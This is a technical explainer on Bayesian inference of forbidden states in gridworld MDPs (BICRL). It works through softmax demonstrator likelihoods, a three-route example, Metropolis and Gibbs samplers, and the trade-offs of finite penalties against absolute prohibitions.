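# Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling of forbidden states in gridworlds and other tabular environments

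## What is being inferred, and why is one best guess not enough?

Constraint inference means watching someone act and working out which places they were not allowed to enter. Suppose a learner knows a building's layout and a walker's destination, and sees the walker take a long corridor when a shorter one leads to the same place. One natural explanation is that the shorter corridor was off limits. The task is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers the reward from behaviour, but here the learner already knows the reward and infers the prohibitions.

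Prohibitions are treated separately because rewards describe them poorly. Scobee (2020) writes in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can capture behaviour that people discourage, but not behaviour that must never occur, such as a robot hitting a pedestrian.

Early methods returned a single set of constraints. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) proposed computing a probability distribution over constraints instead. Its method, Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of techniques for drawing samples from distributions too large to write out in full. An earlier workshop version, *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, 2021), already argued for a distribution, mainly because it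 lets a learner choose which demonstration to ask for next and plan cautiously where it is unsure.

### The environment and the demonstrator

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a list of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for every step. In a gridworld, the usual small example, the states are the cells of a grid and the actions are moves to neighbouring cells. "Tabular" means the list of states is short enough to store in a table.

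The learner knows the nominal reward, which is the task's reward before any constraint is added. It might be minus one per step, so that short paths score best. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a generic car model with states for speeds up to 500 km/h. The law on a particular road forbids every state above 100 km/h, but the generic model does not include that limit. A nominal reward can also come from observing the same place before the constraint existed.

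Assuming a known reward is a strong simplification. Different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the field fixes the reward to make the remaining problem more tractable. Any error in this nominal reward then becomes false evidence about the constraints. If the walker takes the long corridor because it likes the view, a learner whose nominal reward omits that preference will treat the choice as evidence that the short corridor is forbidden.

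The unknown is a set of forbidden states. BICRL represents it as an indicator vector with one entry per state, which is 1 if the state is forbidden and 0 otherwise. (*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses one binary indicator per feature of the environment instead.) The data are demonstrations, which record the states the demonstrator visited and the actions taken there.

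To get from a candidate indicator vector to a prediction about behaviour, the learner needs to know how good each action is. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward that a demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ permitted there. The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Forbidding a state removes the actions that lead into it, which can lower the maximum and, in turn, the action values at states many steps away. A single flipped digit can therefore change the action values across much of the grid.

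Real demonstrators do not always pick the best action. The usual model is the softmax demonstrator, who picks better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all permitted actions a′, and β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach those of a perfect optimiser. With β = 1, an action worth 2 more than its rival is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) used this likelihood to infer rewards, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) still calls it the standard model.

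Multiplying these probabilities over every recorded state and action gives the likelihood of the demonstrations D under an indicator vector c. The full probability would also include the chance of each transition, but those factors are the same for every c and cancel, as Bajgar and colleagues note for the parallel case of rewards. Bayes' rule then turns likelihoods into the posterior:

P(c | D) = P(D | c) P(c) / Σ P(D | c′) P(c′)

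The sum in the denominator runs over every possible indicator vector c′. A simple prior P(c) gives each state an independent 50% chance of being forbidden. With n states, every vector then has prior probability 1/2ⁿ, so the prior cancels and the posterior is the likelihood rescaled to sum to one. Although this prior weights all vectors equally, it implies that an 81-cell grid has about 40 forbidden cells on average.

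### The greedy method of Scobee and Sastry

Scobee and Sastry started from a nearly identical setup and looked for the single most likely constraint set. They applied the softmax to whole trajectories, making a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is exact only when moves are deterministic. They also gave every constraint set the same prior probability, so the most probable set is the one with the highest likelihood.

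The likelihood of one demonstrated trajectory ξ under a constraint set C is exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C), where Z(C) sums exp(R) over all trajectories that C allows. The numerator is fixed because the reward and the demonstration are given. The only way to raise the likelihood is therefore to shrink Z(C) by forbidding trajectories that the demonstrator would otherwise have been likely to take, without forbidding any that the demonstrator did take.

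Taken literally, this rule has an absurd winner. Every extra constraint that spares the demonstrations shrinks Z(C) or leaves it alone, so the best set forbids everything the demonstrator did not do. Scobee and Sastry saw the problem and considered penalising large sets, but comparing every combination of constraints takes a number of evaluations that grows exponentially. They settled on a greedy procedure:

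1. Start with no constraints.
2. For each candidate, compute the share of expected trajectories that would run into it at least once.
3. Among the candidates that no demonstration touches, add the one with the largest share.
4. Recompute the expected behaviour and repeat, until the improvement in fit falls to a chosen threshold or below.

Fit was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted distribution lies from an observed one. Choosing the best combination of constraints is a form of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. However, after any number of steps, the constraints picked by the greedy method are guaranteed to remove at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

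The test environment was a 9-by-9 grid. The demonstrator had to take the shortest route from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving in any of eight directions. The candidate constraints included cells, actions and coloured features. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the selected constraints agreed with the true ones, but the procedure missed some, such as the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because a demonstrator heading right would rarely make that move anyway. Lower thresholds let in more false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the procedure overfitted. The predicted behaviour matched the data closely, but many of the selected constraints were wrong.

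The procedure also worked on human movement. Sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that Scobee and Sastry had divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three free squares.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) built on this approach to learn constraints with neural networks, and *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extended it to moves with random outcomes. In a gridworld test of that extension, again with 100 demonstrations, the first few constraints raised the likelihood sharply and later ones raised it less. The fifth constraint was still true, but the sixth was a false one, a state right on the boundary of the area that the demonstrations covered. The output list doesn't distinguish the sixth constraint from the first,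 although the evidence for the two was very different.

### Three routes and eight sets

An example small enough to solve by hand shows how much a list of this kind can leave out. A demonstrator must choose between three routes to a goal. Route A has a return (total reward) of −2, route B −4 and route C −6. Each route passes through one cell of its own that may be forbidden, named after the route. In the only demonstration, the demonstrator takes route B.

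Three cells give eight possible sets. The only choice comes at the start, so the action value of each route is its return. With β = 1, the three routes have weights e⁻² = 0.1353, e⁻⁴ = 0.0183 and e⁻⁶ = 0.0025. Prohibitions are absolute for now, so the likelihood of a set is the weight of B divided by the total weight of the routes that remain open.

| Forbidden cells | Open routes | Likelihood | Posterior |
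|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | 0.117 | 0.055 |
| A | B, C | 0.881 | 0.416 |
| C | A, B | 0.119 | 0.056 |
| A and C | B | 1 | 0.472 |
| any set with B (four sets) | B closed | 0 | 0 |

If nothing is forbidden, the demonstrator took B even though A was better, which a softmax demonstrator does here about 12% of the time. Forbidding A makes B the best route available and raises the likelihood to 0.881. Forbidding only C barely raises the likelihood, because the demonstrator would rarely have taken C while A was available. Forbidding both leaves B as the only route, so the likelihood is 1. The four sets that contain B have zero likelihood because the demonstrator walked through that cell.

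The likelihoods sum to 2.117, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. A cell's marginal, the posterior probability that it is forbidden, is the sum of the posteriors of all the sets that contain it. The marginal is (0.881 + 1) / 2.117, or about 0.89, for A; (0.119 + 1) / 2.117, or about 0.53, for C; and 0 for B.

The demonstration therefore provides a good deal of information about A but almost none about C, whose probability rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. B's probability is zero because the model treats prohibitions as absolute. Under that assumption, if the demonstrator entered a forbidden cell by mistake even once, the cell would be permanently inferred to be allowed, which is one reason BICRL uses finite penalties instead.

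The most probable indicator vector, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, marks both A and C as forbidden. Its posterior probability is 0.47, so it is more likely wrong than right. It also marks A and C the same way, so it doesn't show whether one is more likely to be forbidden than the other.

The greedy method reaches the same result. Its first step adds A and improves the fit by 2.02 (using natural logarithms). Adding C improves it by a further 0.127, just above the threshold of 0.1, so the method adds C too. With a threshold of 0.15, it would have left C out. Whether the learner reports C as forbidden or free therefore depends on a threshold that has nothing to do with the demonstrator, and neither report shows that the two possibilities are nearly equally likely.

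The two approaches also respond differently to more data. Scobee and Sastry deliberately chose a measure of fit that depends on the distribution of the demonstrated trajectories and not on their number, so ten demonstrations that all take B produce the same gains as one, 2.02 and 0.127, and the same answer. The posterior changes, because a demonstrator free to use C would take it about one time in eight once A is closed. Ten trips that never visit C are therefore mild evidence that it is forbidden, and its marginal rises to 0.78.

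### Several sets, one detour

In the example, each route has one suspect cell, so forbidding that cell is the same as closing the route. In most grids, a route can have several. Suppose route A runs through two suspect cells in sequence, A1 and A2. Forbidding either one, or both, closes the route. After one demonstration of B, the probability that at least one of the two is forbidden is 0.96, but each cell's own marginal is only 0.64. The two cells tie under the greedy method, so it adds whichever comes first in its list. It then leaves the other out, because the route is already closed and forbidding a second cell gains nothing.

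More trips along B will not break this tie. With unlimited demonstrations, it becomes certain that route A is closed, but the three ways of closing it remain equally probable and each marginal probability settles at two thirds. Liu and colleagues illustrate the same ambiguity with three different forbidden regions that each explain the same curved path, and they call the problem ill-posed for that reason. In the setting of rewards, Bajgar and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that shrinks with more demonstrations from uncertainty that would remain with any amount of data, and a point estimate hides both.

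The ambiguity also affects what "forbidden" can mean. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) showed that constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the states where failure has already happened. For example, if a one-way passage leads only to a forbidden cell, a careful demonstrator avoids both, and the demonstrations alone cannot show where the prohibition begins. The distinction hardly matters for a robot in the same building, but it would matter if somebody opened a second exit from the passage.

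A full posterior is one of several ways to handle ambiguity. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019) generate trajectories that the demonstrator could have taken and that would have scored better on the task, treat these as unsafe, and learn a guaranteed subset of the constraint. Under this method, A is definitely forbidden and C remains undecided in the three-route example. The method is attractive when demonstrators are reliable, but it assumes that they never pass up a better route by mistake, and the softmax model gives that mistake a 12% probability.

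Ramachandran and Amir advised against reporting only the posterior's peak when inferring rewards, because the posterior typically has several peaks and the highest is less representative than an average. The posterior in the two-cell version of route A also has several peaks. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise warns that a single estimate may be inaccurate and prefers a distribution over all possible constraints.

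Given the marginals above, 0.89 for A and 0.53 for C, a planner can stay out of A and, before deciding about C, ask for a demonstration that starts where the best route would go through C if C were allowed. It would have no reason to ask if it were given only the list "A, C", because the list leaves out how uncertain C is.

### From eight sets to 2^81

These figures came from listing every possible set. Each cell doubles the number of sets, so a 9-by-9 grid has 2^81, or about 2.4 × 10^24. A computer that scored a billion sets per second would need about 77 million years to score them all.

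Ruling out the cells that the demonstrator visited still leaves too many possible sets to enumerate. A trip along the bottom row rules out at least nine cells, but that can leave 72 in doubt, and checking every combination of them would take about 150,000 years of computing. Strong prior knowledge can make enumeration feasible. If at most five cells are forbidden, only about 27 million sets remain. If as many as ten may be forbidden, there are more than two trillion, and each set has its own action values to compute.

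Sampling avoids listing every set, because a marginal is an average over the posterior and a modest random sample estimates an average well. A thousand independent draws would give the marginal of any cell with a standard error of at most 0.016, whether the grid had 81 cells or 8,100. The draws are hard to make because the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over all 2^81 sets. Ramachandran and Amir faced the same problem with rewards and pointed to Markov chains as a solution. A chain that moves from one candidate to the next needs only the ratio of their probabilities, and the denominator cancels in that ratio.

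## How does the chain move from one set of forbidden states to another?

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next position depends only on the current one. In BICRL, each position is a guess at which states are forbidden, marked by an indicator vector, and at the penalty for entering them. Each step changes a small part of the guess, compares how well the old and new versions fit the demonstrations, and keeps one of them. Over a long run, the chain visits each guess in proportion to its posterior probability, so BICRL can estimate the posterior by counting visits instead of summing over 2^81 sets of forbidden states.

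### The walk over reward vectors

The scheme goes back to PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler for inferring rewards. Each state has an unknown reward, so a guess is a vector of n real numbers, one per state, which PolicyWalk restricts to a grid with spacing δ. At each step, the sampler picks a neighbouring grid point uniformly at random and computes the action values for the rewards at that point. It moves there with probability min{1, P(new)/P(old)}, where P is the posterior, and otherwise stays where it is.

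BICRL's chain moves over indicator vectors, which mark each state as forbidden or not, and a single real-valued penalty that all forbidden states share. Two vectors are neighbours if they differ in exactly one state. PolicyWalk has to learn how good or bad each state is, whereas BICRL takes that from the nominal reward and only has to learn whether each state is forbidden. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a reward sampler that scales better than PolicyWalk on discrete problems.

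### One iteration, step by step

Papadimitriou and Brown later published a sampler of the same kind, called PBICRL, which learns from a person's preferences between demonstrations. Its pseudocode carries over to BICRL once a planning solve and the softmax likelihood replace the preference model:

```
Input: demonstrations D, iterations K, interval f, step size σ

 1  draw c at random from {0,1}^n and a penalty w < 0
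 2  Q ← planning solve for (c, w);  L ← likelihood of D under Q
 3  for i = 1, ..., K:
 4      c' ← c;  w' ← w
 5      if i is a multiple of f:
 6          w' ← w + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ
 7      else:
 8          pick a state j uniformly at random;  c'[j] ← 1 − c[j]
 9      Q' ← planning solve for (c', w');  L' ← likelihood of D under Q'
10      with probability min(1, L'/L):
11          c ← c';  w ← w';  L ← L'
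12      store (c, w)
```

Nearly all the computation is in line 9, the planning solve, which adds w to the reward for entering any state that c' marks as forbidden and then computes action values for the whole environment. PBICRL, the later method, skips this step because its likelihood depends only on the total reward along each recorded path. *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley dissertation that covers both samplers, lists this among PBICRL's main advantages.

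Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that BICRL can learn from partial trajectories and even from state-action pairs that don't connect. This is possible because each recorded state-action pair contributes its own factor to the likelihood. In practice, a program works with logarithms because the product of a few thousand probabilities is too small for ordinary floating-point numbers.

The parameter f is the interval between penalty steps, so a larger value makes them rarer, although Papadimitriou and Brown call their version a sampling frequency. With f = 10, the chain proposes flipping an indicator in nine of every ten iterations and adjusts the penalty in the tenth. Over 10,000 iterations on an 81-cell grid, that gives 1,000 penalty steps and 9,000 proposed flips, or about 111 proposed flips per cell. Setting f = 1 would be a mistake because the indicators would never change.

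The Gaussian step can also propose a positive w, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. A safe remedy is to reject any such proposal and store the current sample again.

### Which action values go into the likelihood?

PolicyWalk uses the action values defined earlier, which assume optimal choices after the current move. Liu and colleagues instead write BICRL's likelihood with soft action values, which replace the maximum over next actions with log Σ exp Q(s′, a′). A soft value is higher when the demonstrator has several good options left.

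The choice between optimal and soft values makes no difference in the three-route example, where the only decision comes at the start. It does matter at a junction where the left turn leads to two passages and the right turn to one, all with the same return. With β = 1, optimal values make the two turns equally likely, while soft values make left twice as likely as right. If one of the left passages is forbidden, a right turn becomes 1.5 times as probable under soft values, but its probability under optimal values doesn't change. A demonstrator's right turn is therefore evidence that a left passage is forbidden under soft values, but not under optimal values.

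BICRL probably uses optimal values, as PolicyWalk does. The formula in the survey is only weak evidence against this, because it also fails to describe a finite penalty. It multiplies the penalty by the logarithm of a feasibility indicator. If that indicator is 0 for a forbidden move, the logarithm is minus infinity, so the move is impossible whatever the penalty, and there would be no reason to sample the penalty. The chain works with either kind of value, but the two define different posteriors.

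### Why the visits match the posterior

Lines 10 and 11 implement the Metropolis rule. It always accepts a proposal that explains the demonstrations at least as well as the current sample, and accepts a worse one with probability equal to the proposal's likelihood divided by the current sample's. Because the chain sometimes accepts worse proposals, it samples from a distribution over sets of forbidden states instead of stopping at a nearby local maximum, as it would if it accepted only improvements.

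The proof that the proportions come out right is short. Write π(x) for the posterior probability of a guess x, and q(x → y) for the chance of proposing y from x. Proposals are symmetric, meaning q(x → y) = q(y → x). A flip from x to y has probability 1/n, and so does the flip back. For the penalty, a Gaussian step of +0.3 is as likely as one of −0.3. The long-run flow of the chain from x to a different guess y is then

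π(x) · q(x → y) · min(1, π(y)/π(x)) = q(x → y) · min(π(x), π(y))

The right-hand side stays the same if x and y trade places, so the flow from x to y equals the flow from y to x, a property called detailed balance. If every pair is in balance, no guess gains or loses probability overall, and a sample distributed according to π before the step still has that distribution after it. The argument applies to flips and penalty steps separately, so each kind of move leaves π unchanged, and so does alternating them on a fixed schedule.

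Detailed balance ensures that once the chain's distribution matches the posterior, it stays there, but the chain must also converge to the posterior from any starting point. This requires the chain to be irreducible, meaning that it can reach every indicator vector from every other. Any two vectors are at most n flips apart, and with a finite penalty every vector gives the demonstrations positive probability, so each of those flips has some chance of being accepted. The chain must also not cycle through groups of vectors in a fixed order, and rejections prevent this by making it stay in place at irregular times. These conditions guarantee that the chain eventually converges, but they don't limit how long it takes, and a chain on a large grid can be very slow.

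### The prior in the acceptance rule

The Metropolis rule uses the ratio of posteriors, but line 10 uses the ratio of likelihoods. The two are equal only if the prior is flat, such as when each state has an independent 50% chance of being forbidden and all penalties in some fixed range are equally likely. With any other prior, line 10 would have to multiply the likelihood ratio by the prior ratio.

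The choice of prior can change the answer a great deal. Suppose each cell in the three-route example has a prior probability of only 5% of being forbidden. Forbidding one more cell then multiplies the ratio by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The single trip along route B raises A's probability of being forbidden from 5% to 28%, compared with 50% to 89% under the flat prior.

Liu and colleagues instead describe BICRL as starting from an uninformative prior and then using each run's posterior as the prior for the next. This is correct if every run brings new demonstrations, but their formula conditions on the same demonstrations each time, so it would count the same evidence repeatedly. After ten runs on the one trip along B, C's marginal would be 0.78, the value that ten separate trips would justify.

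The Metropolis rule doesn't require such a step, and PBICRL's pseudocode doesn't contain one. The survey may be loosely describing how each proposal starts from the previous sample. An implementation of BICRL should keep the prior fixed.

### Flips in the three-route example

In the three-route example with absolute prohibitions, the likelihoods of the sets without B were 0.117 for {}, 0.881 for {A}, 0.119 for {C} and 1 for {A, C}. The table gives the acceptance probability for every flip between the sets.

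| Flip | Likelihood ratio | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| {} to {A} | 7.51 | 100% |
| {A} to {} | 0.133 | 13% |
| {} to {C} | 1.02 | 100% |
| {C} to {} | 0.984 | 98% |
| {A} to {A, C} | 1.14 | 100% |
| {A, C} to {A} | 0.881 | 88% |
| {C} to {A, C} | 8.39 | 100% |
| {A, C} to {C} | 0.119 | 12% |
| any of these to a set with B | 0 | 0% |

The chain accepts the first proposal to mark A as forbidden, but only about one in eight proposals to unmark it. It accepts almost every proposal to mark or unmark C.

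The moves between {} and {A} illustrate detailed balance. The chain spends 5.5% of its time at {}, proposes flipping A a third of the time and always accepts, so the flow from {} to {A} is 0.055 × 1/3 × 1 = 0.018 per iteration. The flow from {A} to {} is 0.416 × 1/3 × 0.133, which is also 0.018.

In the long run the chain accepts 39% of its proposals. After each rejection, line 12 stores the old sample again. These repeats are necessary because they record the extra time the chain spends at sets that are hard to leave. If the program stored only accepted samples, it would estimate A's marginal at 0.81 instead of 0.89.

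A finite penalty barely changes the table. With w = −10, the ratio from {} to {A} is still 7.51. The main difference is in the last row, where the chain now accepts a flip from {} that forbids B about once in 19,000 attempts instead of never.

### The random start and burn-in

That small probability is important at the start. If the demonstrator crossed nine cells of a grid, a random indicator vector has a 1 in 512 chance of marking none of them as forbidden. Under absolute prohibitions, almost every random start would therefore have zero likelihood, as would most of its neighbours, and the acceptance ratio would usually be zero divided by zero. Under a finite penalty, the ratio is defined from the first iteration and generally favours removing the prohibition on cells that the demonstrator crossed.

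The early samples depend on the starting point. If the three-route chain starts at {}, the probability that it has A marked is 0.33 after one iteration, 0.54 after two and 0.88 after ten, close to the long-run value of 0.89. Researchers usually discard the early samples, called the burn-in. A chain over 81 cells needs a much longer burn-in than a chain over three, since after 81 randomly proposed flips, about 37% of the cells have not been proposed even once.

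*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), which samples reward weights with a Gaussian proposal, gives an idea of typical settings. It ran 200,000 steps from a random start, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th sample, leaving 9,750. Keeping only some of the samples, called thinning, makes the stored samples less alike and saves memory, but it doesn't make the estimates from a given run more accurate, because the discarded samples also contain information. These settings depended on a likelihood that needed no planning solve. If each step needs one, 200,000 steps can take a lot of computation.

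### What to read off the samples

After burn-in, the stored samples form a table with one row per iteration and one column per state. The average of each column estimates the marginal probability that the state is forbidden. The column averages are the posterior mean of the indicator vector, which Liu and colleagues call the expected a posteriori estimate. In the three-route example, this estimate is (0.89, 0, 0.53), which is not a set of forbidden states.

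The rows also show how the cells depend on each other, which the averages do not. When route A ran through two suspect cells in sequence, each had a marginal probability of 0.64 of being forbidden. Treating the cells as independent would give a probability of 0.87 that at least one is forbidden, but counting the rows in which at least one is marked gives the correct answer, 0.96.

Turning marginals into a list of forbidden cells can fail badly for the same reason. Suppose a route passes through three suspect cells, the demonstrations make it almost certain that the route is closed, and the prior strongly favours small sets. Each cell then has a marginal of about one third. A learner that reports only cells above one half would report none of them, and a robot relying on that report could take the closed route. The MAP estimate would mark one of the three cells, probably the wrong one, but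 this would still close the route.

The most frequent sample can serve as the MAP estimate when there are only four possible sets, but with 2^81 the chain may never visit the same vector twice. A program then has to record the posterior score of each sample (the likelihood, if the prior is flat) and keep the best, though the chain may not have visited the MAP set at all. Papadimitriou and Brown write that PBICRL returns the MAP estimate, but the last line of their pseudocode returns the chain's current sample, which is a random draw. In the three-route example, that draw would be the MAP set only 47% of the time.

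Ramachandran and Amir proved that if the reward is uncertain, the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean of the reward. A finite penalty is part of the reward, so the result applies to BICRL, and the planner should penalize each state by the average, over all samples, of its indicator times the penalty. With a penalty of −10, a cell with a 5% chance of being forbidden would get an average penalty of −0.5. If each step has a reward of −1, the planner would enter that cell to save a single step. That is sensible if the penalty measures real harm, but a planner that must never enter a forbidden state should instead avoid every cell whose marginal probability of being forbidden exceeds some small threshold.

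### Gibbs sampling

Instead of proposing a flip and then accepting or rejecting it, a sampler can redraw the indicator from its exact conditional probability, given all the others. This is Gibbs sampling. Let L₁ be the likelihood with state j forbidden and L₀ the likelihood with it free, with everything else as it is now. Under the flat prior, the sampler sets the indicator to 1 with probability

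L₁ / (L₁ + L₀)

For A, with C free, this probability is 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.117), or 88%, whether or not A is currently marked. The update takes as much computation as a Metropolis flip, because one of the two likelihoods is already in memory and computing the other takes one planning solve. Detailed balance also holds, because the chance of ending at each value is proportional to its posterior probability.

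A Gibbs redraw is always less likely than a Metropolis flip to change a single yes-or-no indicator. If both values are equally probable, a Metropolis flip always succeeds, while a Gibbs redraw leaves the indicator unchanged half the time. In general, Metropolis switches with probability min(1, r) and Gibbs with probability r/(1 + r), where r is the likelihood ratio of the new value to the current one. When both samplers pick states at random, the long-run averages from Metropolis flips are therefore at least as precise as those from Gibbs redraws.

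Gibbs sampling is more useful for redrawing several unknowns at once, which is called blocked Gibbs sampling. Redrawing two indicators together can move the chain directly from "only A1 is forbidden" to "only A2 is forbidden". But a block of k indicators has 2^k combinations, and the sampler has to compute a likelihood for each one.

Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this difficulty when they taught robots from a single demonstration. Their method splits the demonstration into segments, each with its own subgoal and local constraints. For example, a robot passing a clamp along a pipe moves freely until it reaches the pipe, and must then keep the clamp aligned with it. Each constraint requires a feature, such as the distance from the pipe's centreline, to stay within a fixed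 margin of its average over the segment. The model assigns zero probability to any transition into a state that violates a constraint.

The sampler alternates between two redraws:

1. With the segments held fixed, it redraws each segment's subgoal and constraints together.
2. With the subgoals and constraints held fixed, it reassigns each step of the demonstration to a segment. The prior favours segments that already contain many steps but always leaves some chance of starting a new one, so nobody has to choose the number of segments in advance.

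Both redraws use the softmax likelihood with optimal action values. Park and colleagues allowed either all of the candidate constraints or none to be active in a segment, instead of considering every combination. They also computed the action values before sampling, for each subgoal and a limited range of feature averages. Their estimate is the most frequent sample, so the method returns a single answer even though it samples from a posterior.

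After one demonstration on a straight pipe, the simulated robot used the learned constraints to move the clamp along a pipe with several bends in 95 to 98 of 100 attempts, depending on a setting that controls the number of segments. The same approach without constraints failed every time. This is good evidence that local constraints generalise better than subgoals alone, but the experiment doesn't test whether the sampled probabilities were accurate. BICRL's problem is also harder in one respect, because its 81 separate indicators allow 2^81 constraint sets. The all-or-none rule allows only two per segment, few enough to compute the action values in advance.

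## Why replace a prohibition with a finite penalty, and what does that change?

Scobee and Sastry modelled a prohibition by deleting every action that leads into a forbidden state. BICRL leaves those actions available and charges for them. The charge comes from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent collects as much reward as it can while keeping its expected violations within a budget ε:

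maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ₊₁)] ≤ ε

Here c(s) is the indicator of state s, and ε = 0 is an absolute prohibition. The usual way to solve such a problem is to move the constraint into the objective with a multiplier w ≤ 0, which gives the Lagrangian:

L(π, w) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + w · (E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ₊₁)] − ε)

If the policy π exceeds the budget, a more negative w lowers its score without limit. Both expectations run over the same steps, so they combine into one sum, and the leftover −wε is the same for every policy. With w fixed, the agent therefore faces an ordinary MDP whose reward is the nominal reward plus the penalty times the indicator:

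R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a) + w · c(s′)

Papadimitriou and Brown interpret the multiplier w as the average penalty the agent incurs for violating constraints. In constrained reinforcement learning, a solver adjusts w until the agent complies. BICRL instead treats w as an unknown property of the demonstrator and samples it along with the indicators.

For an agent that plans perfectly, a finite penalty can do everything a prohibition does. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in deterministic systems with failure states the agent must never enter, any large enough finite penalty makes the optimal behaviour safe wherever safety is possible, and also optimal for the constrained task. In the three-route example, route A is worth 2 more than route B, so an optimal agent avoids a forbidden A once the penalty exceeds 2. A softmax demonstrator still takes A occasionally,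 about once in 3,400 trips when only A is forbidden and w = −10.

The logarithmic formula that Liu and colleagues give for BICRL leaves forbidden moves impossible, but it suits the neural-network methods in their survey. Those methods learn a feasibility strictly between 0 and 1 for each move, so its logarithm is finite. For example, a move with a feasibility of 0.01 receives a penalty of 4.6 times the multiplier.

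### Do absolute prohibitions stop the chain?

One argument for finite penalties is that absolute prohibitions would give most indicator vectors zero likelihood, so a chain could not move between them. Statisticians have relaxed constraints for similar reasons. *Distance-to-Set Priors and Constrained Bayesian Inference* (2022) replaces a sharp constraint on a parameter with a penalty on its distance from the permitted region, because the sharp version may be hard to sample. *Bayesian Constraint Relaxation* (2018) also gives values outside the permitted region some probability, with a setting that controls how much.

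For a softmax demonstrator, however, the argument is wrong. Under absolute prohibitions, a set of forbidden states is possible if it gives every demonstration a positive probability. Removing a state from a possible set leaves all the recorded actions permitted, and a softmax demonstrator takes every permitted action with positive probability, so the smaller set is also possible. The chain can therefore unmark the states of any possible set one at a time until it reaches the empty set, then mark the states of any other possible set in the same way. It rejects any impossible sets proposed along the way, but it can still reach every possible set.

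Under absolute prohibitions, a random start almost always has zero likelihood. This problem is minor because starting the chain from the empty set solves it.

A penalty can also help a chain move without becoming part of the model. In *A multi-functional analyzer uses parameter constraints to improve the efficiency*, Wang, He and colleagues (2013) sampled yes-or-no indicators for groups of genes, where logic rules out some combinations. Their chain could enter these combinations with a penalty of 5 units of log-probability per violation. About a third of the states satisfied the rules, and they discarded the rest, so the remaining samples followed the original constrained posterior. The sampler mixed well, whereas their earlier attempts to restrict the moves had been less successful. BICRL's penalty cannot be removed in this way because it is part of the demonstrator's reward and changes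 the likelihoods, so ease of sampling alone is a weak reason to adopt it.

The argument is stronger if the demonstrator always acts optimally. Suppose the data consist of two separate recorded moves, each step has a reward of -1, and we don't know whether two cells, X and Y, are forbidden.

- At one junction, the demonstrator ignores a 3-step shortcut through X and then Y, and takes a 5-step detour. Going through X and avoiding Y would take 7 steps. At least one of the cells must be forbidden.
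- At another junction, the demonstrator enters a hall. From that junction, the goal is 3 steps away through the hall and Y, 8 steps through the hall and X alone, and 12 steps by a path around the hall. At least one of the cells must be open.

The only possible sets are {X} and {Y}. A chain that flips one cell at a time must pass through the empty set or {X, Y} to get from one to the other. Both have zero likelihood, so the chain never crosses. A penalty of −5 would reconnect them through {X, Y}, because with both cells forbidden, going through the hall would still be worth incurring the penalty once, but the shortcut would not be worth taking.

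This disconnection cannot occur with complete trajectories in a deterministic environment. Marking more unvisited cells as forbidden then only removes alternative routes, so the recorded routes remain optimal and the chain can move from one possible set to another through their union. But BICRL also accepts partial trajectories and disjoint state-action pairs, which can cause the disconnection.

### Slips and broken rules

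The better reason for a finite penalty is that demonstrators sometimes enter forbidden states. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) uses gridworlds with eight directions of movement, where each action has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. A demonstrator walking beside a forbidden cell therefore has a 1.25% chance of slipping into it at each step. If every trip includes three such steps, the chance of at least one slip is 31% over ten trips and 98% over a hundred. If prohibitions are absolute, a single slip rules out every candidate set of forbidden states that contains that cell, including the true set, so a larger dataset is more likely to exclude the truth.

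An absolute prohibition is also hard to define in such a world. Every action taken next to the forbidden cell carries some risk of entering it, so banning all risky actions would leave no actions available there. Liu and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier work on random outcomes, which bans an action only if its probability of entering the forbidden state exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 5% would ban walking straight at the cell and allow the other seven directions.

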